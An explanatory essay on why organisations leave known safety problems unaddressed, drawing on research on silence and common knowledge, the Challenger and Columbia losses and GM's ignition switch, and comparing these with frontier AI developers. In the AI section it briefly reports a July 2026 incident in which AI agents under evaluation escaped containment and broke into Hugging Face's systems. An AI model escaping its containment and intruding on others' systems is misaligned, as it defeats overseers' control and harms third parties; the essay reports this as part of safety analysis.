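# Why known safety problems at AI developers go unaddressed: internal dissent and public disclosure

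## What it means for a safety problem to be known and left alone

Organisations that run hazardous technology often learn of a safety problem well before it hurts anyone. Engineers, testers or customers report it, and the organisation carries on. Researchers in sociology, management and engineering have studied this pattern for decades, mainly through the records of large accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work, with Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among its examples, and concludes that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". It argues that the same preconditions exist across the information technology sector, including AI. In recent years, staff of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have similarly complained that their employers knew of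 a danger and did not deal with it.

Such complaints raise the question of why disclosure can matter when the people who could fix a fault already know about it. They learn nothing from a newspaper report or an open letter, yet some disclosures have led to recalls, dismissals and new laws, while others drew a few days of attention and changed nothing. The answer depends on who knew, whether they knew that others knew, and what had kept them from acting.

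A *known problem* is a safety defect or risk already recognised by people who could report it or act on it. Recognition comes in degrees. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Max Bazerman, a Harvard professor who studies what he calls "predictable surprises", thinks the truth often lies somewhere between failing to notice bad news and noticing it but failing to act. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because after an accident the memo that predicted it stands out from all those that predicted accidents that never happened. A warning in the files is therefore weak evidence that a company knew. How much it shows depends on how specific the warning was, who read it, and how many other warnings competed with it at the time.

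### Who knows, and who knows that others know

In a large company, knowledge of a problem may exist only in pieces. MIT Sloan's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* gives the example of the recall of millions of Firestone tyres from Ford Explorers, where nobody in the organisation had enough information to see the whole situation. A warranty clerk, an engineer and a lawyer can each hold one piece and behave reasonably. Harvard Business Review's *Sense and Reliability* (2003), summarising an article by Bazerman and Michael Watkins, lists departmental silos that fragment and distort information among the barriers to foreseeing a disaster.

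Sometimes a single team understands the whole problem but has no power to stop the product, and sometimes management understands it too. According to MIT Sloan, people at Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, noticed the warning signals and did not act on them. Customers, academics and *third-party evaluators* (outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices) may also recognise a defect that staff have missed or played down, but they rarely see the internal evidence and cannot order a repair.

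Game theorists say a group has *mutual knowledge* of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, whether or not they know that the others do. The fact is *common knowledge* when everyone also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. If every engineer on a team privately thinks a launch date is unsafe but assumes the others are content with it, the team has mutual knowledge. Once a colleague says in front of the whole team that the date is unsafe, the team has common knowledge.

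The difference matters for what Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls coordination problems, in which each person wants to join an action only if others do. His example is two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both of them for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other goes. If one of them cannot tell whether the other heard, he stays on the bus. Even if he sees her look up and so knows that she heard, she may not know that he heard. In that case she will stay on, and so will he. Chwe concludes that each must know that the other knows, and so on through every further level. He also addresses the common objection that nobody reasons through so many layers. For practical purposes, an event that people can see each other attending largely provides this shared knowledge, which is why his main cases are ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts.

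He also observes that censors usually come down hardest on public communication. A *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract that forbids a person to criticise a company, fits that observation because it stops the signer from sharing what they know with a wide audience. Even when a problem is common knowledge, people may not raise it. ScienceBlog's *The Power of Silence in Open Secrets Shapes Workplaces, Communities* reports on the philosopher Sam Berstler's work on open secrets, which everybody knows and nobody mentions. Berstler argues that they can become harder to address over time.

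### Four reasons for inaction

Bazerman traces predictable surprises to cognitive, organisational and political causes. These correspond roughly to three reasons why an organisation might leave a known problem alone: the decision-makers do not understand it, nobody is responsible for it, or the decision-makers stand to lose more by fixing it than by leaving it. Research on silence at work adds a fourth reason, which is that people are afraid to raise the problem.

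People can misunderstand a safety problem despite a good deal of evidence. At Enron, according to MIT Sloan, people misread the signals because they seemed to fit what the organisation already believed. Kroll and colleagues describe a subtler failure in an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, yet they used past spending to measure how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underrated their needs. *Normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm, can also lead to misunderstanding, since it changes what managers take a warning to mean. When decision-makers misunderstand a problem, publicity should help only if it brings in somebody who can show them what they have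 got wrong.

The signs are different when a problem is left alone because no one is responsible for it. Each department acknowledges the problem but can truthfully say that another should fix it. No one has to be ignorant or afraid for this to happen. Publicity may then help simply by making a regulator, a court or a chief executive name someone to answer for the problem.

Cost is the first explanation that critics of companies give, and documents often support it. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Publicity can change a company's calculation, because doing nothing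 may then lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. But an accusation that a company put cost first is hard to assess. Every company leaves some risks alone because they are small and expensive to fix, and until something goes wrong, a defensible decision of that sort looks much like a reckless one.

Fear affects the people who would have to report a problem to management, so it can produce the other three reasons. For example, managers may fail to understand a problem because nobody has described it to them frankly. Most real cases will involve more than one reason, and the useful question is which one, if removed, would have led to a repair. Kroll and colleagues write about AI systems already in use, and they reject the debate over catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from safety science. Their evidence therefore supports their comparison better for product harms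 than for warnings about systems that no one has yet built.

### Why staff object, leave or say nothing

*Internal dissent* is disagreement with a safety decision that staff voice inside the organisation. The economist Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline: *exit*, or leaving, and *voice*, or pressing for change from within. Exit often weakens voice because the people who leave stop arguing. Loyalty delays their departure and gives voice time to work. For example, a tester uses voice when she tells the head of research that a model is unsafe, and loyalty keeps her arguing for another six months before she exits by resigning.

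A worried employee's third option is to stay and say nothing. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) treats this silence as a collective phenomenon, the widespread withholding of information about potential problems. For example, six people may know that a safety test failed, but they all remember a colleague who complained and then missed a promotion, so the report to the director says the project is on schedule.

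Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, trace employees' silence to two beliefs, that speaking up is dangerous and that it would change nothing. Managers help to create both. They tend to find criticism from subordinates less credible and more threatening than criticism from above, and many assume that employees are self-interested, that senior people know best and that agreement is healthy. Staff then judge the risk of speaking up from rumour, which can exaggerate it. A single missed promotion after a complaint may convince a whole department that management punishes dissent. Managers who hear no objections may then assume that staff agree with them.

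The survey evidence shows that the experience is common, though it does not establish how common. Morrison and Milliken cite a poll of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also report that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern. The same percentage appears in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, which summarises a 2003 study by the two researchers and a colleague. That study was based on interviews with 40 employees, so the two figures may well describe the same small group. The belief that speaking up would make no difference ranked third among the reasons people in the study gave for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint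 research on employee silence*.

In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed that, besides fear and a sense of futility, people keep quiet because they expect someone else to speak. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the more widely people thought an issue was known, the less willing they were to raise it, even after the researchers controlled for whether participants felt safe and whether they thought speaking would help.

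A standard model in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, gives the logic. Suppose *n* people know of a fault. Each gains *b* if anyone reports it, and whoever reports it pays a cost *c*, smaller than *b*. If everyone reasons alike and decides alone, each stays silent with the probability *q* at which speaking and waiting are equally attractive:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

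Adding witnesses makes a report less likely. When *c* is half of *b*, two witnesses each speak half the time, so the chance that neither speaks is 25 per cent. With ten witnesses, each speaks about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 46 per cent.

This seems to contradict Chwe, who holds that knowing what others know makes it easier to act. Both results can hold, depending on how many people need to speak up. If one report would be enough, each of many witnesses has an excuse to wait for someone else to make it. If management can ignore one objector but not forty, each of the forty needs to know that the others will speak up too, and privately knowing that they all share a worry is not enough. A safety problem can move from the first situation to the second when one person reports it and management does nothing. The staff letters of 2026 raise the question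 of how a few early speakers can draw in others.

Some employees go further than silence and say the opposite of what they think. In 1995, the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his description of a private preference as what a person would express without that pressure. An engineer who tells her husband that a launch is reckless, and then votes "ready" because her director has already done so, falsifies her preference. Her vote does more damage than an abstention would, since anyone who later tallies the votes will count hers as support for the launch. The concept is hard to apply to past events because investigators usually learn about private doubts after the disaster, when people have good reason to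 claim they had them.

*Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to stop it. *Retaliation* is punishing an employee for raising a concern.

### How publicity can matter without new facts

The sociologist Ari Adut's *On Scandal* (2008) gives examples of transgressions that were widely known long before they had consequences. Most French politicians of the twentieth century were known to rely on illegal funds. Then, in the 1990s, legal officials placed at least nine hundred elected officials under examination for corruption, including fifty-three serving or former ministers and a former prime minister. Londoners had long known about Oscar Wilde's sexuality and celebrated him anyway, but after his trials in 1895 he went to prison and later died in exile. Adut argues that "unpublicized yet well-known transgressions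 do not occasion scandals at all", and that publicity changes what the wrongdoing means and how others must respond to it.

Chwe's distinction suggests why. Before the disclosure, a board member or regulator who knew of a problem could act as if he did not, and nobody could be sure that he knew. Afterwards, other people know that he knows, and they can see if he does nothing. That can make inaction harder to justify, force someone to take responsibility and show frightened colleagues that they are not alone. It does little when a decision-maker honestly misunderstands the danger.

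Most disclosures tell some people something new and confirm what others already knew. Hussain and Tangirala point out in *Why Open Secrets Exist in Organizations* that the *New York Times* report on the film producer Harvey Weinstein shocked the public but confirmed what Hollywood insiders already knew. After it was published, insiders could no longer overlook what they knew.

Adut's theory is about transgressions, and a faulty part or a badly trained model is not one in itself. It becomes one when somebody shows that managers knew about it and left it alone, which is why an internal memo may cause more outrage than the defect it describes. A bigger scandal does not mean that the charge is truer or more serious. Adut notes that allegations sometimes provoke more reaction than uncontested revelations, and cites the Whitewater affair, whose consequences for Bill Clinton had little to do with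 the unproved charges of real estate fraud that began it. Public anger may also pass without *reform*, meaning a change in practice, rules or law that addresses the disclosed problem, not just an apology or a promise.

### Testing, release and employment at AI developers

A frontier developer's own staff do most of the safety testing of a new model. They check, for example, whether it can help with weapons or computer intrusion, how easily users can talk it into harmful answers, and whether it misleads the people it works for. Third-party evaluators may also test it, usually with access that the developer grants and can limit. The testers advise senior management, which makes the decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for instance, an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, which the company's leadership could accept or reject under the oversight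 of a board committee. No American agency has to approve a model before its release the way the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug.

When a developer releases a new model, it usually also publishes a *system card*, a safety report that describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. The developer writes the card and chooses most of what goes in it. Readers can learn from it that a model passed a test, but they will seldom learn that two members of the testing team thought the test was too easy.

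The terms of employment affect whether employees who know of a safety problem will disclose it. Young technology companies pay a large part of salaries in equity (shares or rights to shares) because this saves cash, attracts scarce specialists and gives them a reason to stay. Employees typically earn the equity in instalments over several years, and those who leave early forfeit what they have not yet earned. While the company remains private, they can usually sell their shares only when it allows them to. An employee who makes a damaging disclosure may also lower the value of the equity that she and her colleagues already hold.

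Most American staff also work *at will*, which means the employer may dismiss them without notice or a stated reason, except for reasons the law forbids, such as certain kinds of retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that most OpenAI employees worked at will and could lose "lucrative future payouts" if the company dismissed them. It added that OpenAI's internal channels for whistleblowers ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the complaint.

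## Challenger and Columbia: NASA's known defects

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. In both cases engineers had recorded the defect for years, and some tried to get managers to act on it shortly before the shuttle was lost. Investigators later published memos, test results and testimony, so outsiders can follow the arguments between engineers and managers in unusual detail.

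### The seals, 1977 to 1985

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors in segments under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to a joint in the right booster, where the seals failed and let hot gas through.

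Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, when the joint opened slightly under pressure. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called the design unacceptable. He wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he mentioned hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

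The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, burned a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Managers did not report the burn at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, new tests persuaded Marshall's management that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Marshall therefore reclassified the joint, which had been rated as having a backup, as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied that the waiver was connected to the flight. Managers still believed that the joint had a working backup in all but exceptional cases.

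The original standard allowed no contact between hot gas and the rings, but NASA relaxed it as the damage continued. After more burns on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol argued that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA agreed to fly with some erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5 per cent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later developed the idea of *normalization of deviance* from this history, in which each safe return made a larger departure from the original standard look ordinary.

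NASA's leak test probably made the burns more frequent. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check the rings, and the air could leave holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas then jetted at the rubber. On the first nine flights, inspectors found damage in only one of the joints between booster segments. NASA then raised the test pressure. The commission's table lists damage to these joints on six of the next fifteen flights, although the commission wrote in its text that it was more than half. Engineers at NASA and its booster contractor knew about the holes, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

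In January 1985 a shuttle made the coldest launch until then, with its joints at 53°F. Soot blew past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments, and a secondary ring showed heat damage for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but concluded that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". Thiokol's 18-page briefing for a review at Marshall raised temperature as a concern, but headquarters received a single page that did not mention temperature.

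The erosion was worse on a flight that April. A primary ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas reached the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. In August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this history was enough to require a repair before the next flight.

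Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering on 31 July 1985. He warned that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether that joint held, and the crew could die. Thiokol formed the dedicated team he asked for, but the team struggled to get help from other departments. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!". Ebeling came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had a repair. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December his colleague Brian Russell wrote the case for closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, which he said he did "because I was asked to do it", although the team was still looking for a solution.

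### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in near-freezing weather. That evening they held a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, the vice president to whom Boisjoly had written, presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. He later said that critics had taken his remark about April out of context.

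Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launch. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motor was ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not.

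A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, Thiokol's representative Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told NASA to fly outside the motor's tested range. NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern.

Everyone in the room in Utah now knew of the objection, but the officials with the final say over the launch had not heard of it. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard before the conference that Thiokol was concerned about the cold, and at five the next morning he heard that the concern had been resolved in favour of launch. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. The Rogers Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference.

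### What the temperature data proved

Boisjoly had good physical evidence for his fear, but he could not quantify the risk. In bench tests, Thiokol had squeezed a ring and then moved the metal away from it, as happens when the joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. His other evidence was the soot from the 53°F flight, which was blacker and more extensive than on any other flight.

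Some evidence also supported NASA's position. A flight at 75°F had leaked soot too, and a ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. The proposed limit of 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far. McDonald himself could see why NASA disputed that limit, but he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed the motor had qualified.

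The participants also looked at past flights, but only the seven with heat damage to the rings in the joints between segments. Temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no clear trend in the damage. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of this mistake written by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). Analysts had left the undamaged flights off the plot because they thought those flights provided no information about the effect of temperature. But estimating the risk of damage at a given temperature requires counting the flights without damage as well as those with it.

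With every flight included, the pattern is plain. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty is uninformative because its boosters sank, which leaves 23 flights in all. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged ones is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855, or about 0.4 per cent.

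The leak test complicates this, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure. Six of the fifteen flights from then on had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among those six is 15 / 1,365, or about 1.1 per cent, so temperature still seems to matter. Both this figure and the earlier one somewhat overstate the evidence, because they use a temperature cutoff that investigators chose after seeing the results.

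Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the probability *p* of damage changes with temperature *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *βt*.

A negative *β* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence of this. From this and further analysis of how a damaged seal could fail completely, they estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the launch temperature, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is an extrapolation, since that is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. A 2 per cent risk of disaster on each flight is still high, but it leaves about a 62 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the shuttle's clean record was poor evidence that the joint was safe.

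A better graph might not have stopped the launch. Edward Tufte, a well-known writer on the display of data, thought a simple scatterplot would have been enough. *Representation and Misrepresentation* disputes this, arguing that the engineers did not have all the temperatures, although they had tried to get them, and that Tufte's graph plots the wrong effect. The 1989 analysis may have a similar flaw, because it counts both rings that only burned and rings that leaked, while the engineers mainly feared a leak. NASA also had little interest in such calculations. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said, "Statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

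### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's view that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejects the reading that managers saw the danger, weighed it against the schedule and took a chance. After years of survivable damage, such damage had come to seem normal. Schedule pressure had shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted to wait. The division of labour also kept information from people who needed it, which Vaughan calls *structural secrecy*. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe Challenger as a failure to combine what people across NASA and its contractors already knew about a risk.

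Much of the evidence fits Vaughan's account. Engineers openly measured and recorded the burns, and managers calculated safety margins, which people who thought they were gambling would be unlikely to do. Many engineers shared the managers' confidence for years. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions because the rings kept contact during the first 0.17 seconds. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Hardy was appalled but would not overrule the contractor.

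The evidence that managers gambled is strongest for the night before the launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to fear losing NASA's business, because Boisjoly had warned the previous July that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor. Marshall's reporting also looks selective. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the commission found no mention of it in the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight. Mulloy also did not tell his superiors in the launch chain about the argument with Thiokol, which he considered resolved at his level.

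The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. He described people who thought the risk had fallen because they "got away with it last time", which is close to Vaughan's explanation.

Her account seems right for the years up to 1984 but is less complete after the summer of 1985, when several engineers had stopped accepting the damage and were saying so in writing. The night before the launch, managers reversed an explicit recommendation without a new test. Mason said they had been swayed by an older test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Commercial pressure probably reduced the evidence they needed to change their minds, but nothing in the testimony shows that they expected the crew to die. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's conclusion that managers had known, or should have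 known, that the joints were hazardous. The distinction matters because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows he is taking a serious risk, but will do little to correct one who is sincerely wrong about the safety margin.

### Columbia and the decay of the reforms

Senior officials learned new information from the Challenger hearings, and reforms followed. NASA grounded the shuttle until September 1988, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters. But in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly complained that neither organisation had adequately rethought how it assessed risk. A contributor to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recalls that when NASA invited her to study the shuttle in 1988, the agency's head of mission safety and some astronauts were already worried about the tiles that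 protected it from the heat of re-entry.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in one of the carbon panels that shielded the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle. As with the O-rings, the design did not allow for this, since the tank was not supposed to shed debris onto the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which it had pictures. Managers had come to see foam strikes as damage to be repaired between flights. After a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster in October 2002, NASA continued to fly while it investigated the cause.

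Engineers saw the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch and wanted to know how badly it had damaged the wing. The board counted three requests for pictures from military satellites or telescopes, all of which managers cancelled or declined to pursue. Managers asked who had a mandatory need for the images, but the engineers could not demonstrate that need without knowing the extent of the damage. As in 1986, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. The pictures might not have saved the crew, since the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been possible but very difficult.

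The board, with Vaughan's help, found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Pressure to meet the schedule, a weak safety organisation and tolerance of abnormal results had all returned. The new booster joint had outlasted the changes in how people made decisions, perhaps because a joint keeps working even if people forget why it was redesigned, while an independent safety office needs money, staff and managers who accept delay. Through the 1990s NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce, and each safe flight made the precautions look less necessary.

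### The comparison with AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same drift may be under way at AI developers. They compare Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and take four mechanisms from research on such failures. All three cases ended in disaster, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Robinson's 2026 call for AI developers to work like nuclear plants draws on a similar comparison.

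The first mechanism is production pressure. Barkett and colleagues cite competition between developers and rivalry between the United States and China, and claim that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. The pressure is real, but the evidence that the burden of proof has shifted is weak. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for this claim. Three date from 2014 to 2018, before the present race to release chatbots, and one of those three is a theoretical model. None of the four documents a release decision the way the transcript of Thiokol's conference documents the decision to launch Challenger.

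*False assurance from prior success* is the mistake of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that developers make it when they lower the bar for the next model because the last one passed its tests and caused no visible harm. Their main recent example is OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the containment was inadequate, but showing normalization would also require evidence that earlier incident-free tests had made staff less careful.

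Their evidence for structural secrecy is mainly the public departures of safety researchers who said that their employers put products first. These departures may instead show that leaders heard the warnings and disagreed with them, since one of the researchers they name, Jan Leike, was himself an executive at OpenAI.

They think the last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the furthest along. Developers write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the American aviation regulator. This is their best-supported point, although "erosion" is not quite the right word. The regulator had real powers that it gradually delegated, while outside oversight of AI is, as they say, still at a very early stage.

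The analogy has other weaknesses, several of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers could measure the depth of a burn in an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did. The word "deviance" also implies a standard. NASA had a written one, and anyone could see how far practice had moved from it. AI developers have few settled standards, so a practice that looks like drift may be the first attempt at a rule.

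Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence does not prove normalization, because it is also consistent with organisations learning as they go. They propose telling the two apart by comparing successive versions of developers' safety policies. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitors' releases, and the language should become more permissive. They have not yet carried out this test, but it would at least let outsiders look for drift before an accident, which nobody did at NASA.

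## General Motors: a faulty ignition switch that nobody owned

General Motors (GM) approved a weak ignition switch in 2002 and did not recall the cars until February 2014. The people at GM who knew the switch was weak thought it merely annoyed drivers, while the people investigating fatal crashes did not know it was weak. At NASA, by contrast, engineers and managers argued for years about a defect that both sides could describe.

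The fullest account comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. He and his colleagues interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. But he had ties to GM. Insurance Journal (2014) described his law firm, Jenner & Block, as GM's outside counsel, and he was among the lawyers who represented the company when it later settled with prosecutors.

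### From a weak spring to a dead airbag

A small spring-loaded plunger holds a car's key in the "Run" position. GM's specification required 15 to 25 newton-centimetres of torque, or twisting force, to turn the key out of that position. The supplier, Delphi, told a congressional committee that most of the original switches it tested needed less than 10, according to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*. Ten newton-centimetres is about the torque produced by a one-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the axis.

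A heavy key ring or a slight knock could turn the key to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The frontal airbags also lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash.

Delphi found the weakness before production began. Every set of samples it tested in January 2002 fell below specification, Fortune (2014) reported. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, could have changed it and delayed production, but he accepted it in an email to Delphi signed "Ray (tired of the switch from hell)". He later testified that electrical faults in the switch had taken up his attention and that he had set out to make the key easier to turn, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How GM's ignition switch redesign went wrong*. Delphi told the Senate that GM had knowingly approved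 less torque than the original target, which "established the final specification". By that account, the weak switch no longer fell below specification.

### A stall as an inconvenience

Customers, journalists and GM employees experienced engine stalls in the new Chevrolet Cobalt as it went on sale in 2004 and 2005. GM's engineers knew the cause. In February 2005, the company sent dealers a notice that explained the ignition switch's low torque and the risk of a stall, and asked them to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) notes that GM did not send the notice to customers.

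GM treated the stalls as a "customer satisfaction" problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Managers believed that a driver could coast a stalled car safely off the road. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 also missed the most dangerous consequence, which was that the airbags would fail with the key in Accessory. Valukas (2014) called this amazing in his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*.

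Because nobody had called the stall a safety defect, the committees that reviewed it asked whether a repair was worth the money. In March 2005 engineers presented one committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have greatly reduced the stalls for less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. Making that change on all 2.6 million small cars that GM eventually recalled over the switch would have cost less than $2.6 million.

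An accounting rule discouraged managers from proposing the repair. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that managers who wanted a costly change to a shared part also became responsible for its cost in other vehicles. The Cobalt shared its switch with several other models, so a manager who proposed a better one would have become responsible for a cost that was otherwise not assigned to anyone in particular.

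Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, but one of the federal watchdogs who investigated GM said it had refused the cheap repair because of the cost. Both statements can describe the same meetings. Valukas concluded that the engineers weighed cost because they did not realise the defect affected safety.

His explanation is convincing about the airbags but less so about the stalls. In the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), Clarence Ditlow, the consumer group's director, calls the report an "elaborate whitewash". He notes that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that in 1976 a federal court had ruled against GM over a fault that made its cars stop running. An engineer might not have known of the ruling, but GM had fought and lost the case.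 Anyone could see that losing power steering and power brakes on a fast road was dangerous, even without understanding the airbag circuit.

### One part number, two switches

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a stronger spring, the one in Delphi's original drawings. Delphi understood that the changes would address warranty complaints. But DeGiorgio kept the old part number, so anyone who checked GM's records would conclude that older and newer cars had the same switch.

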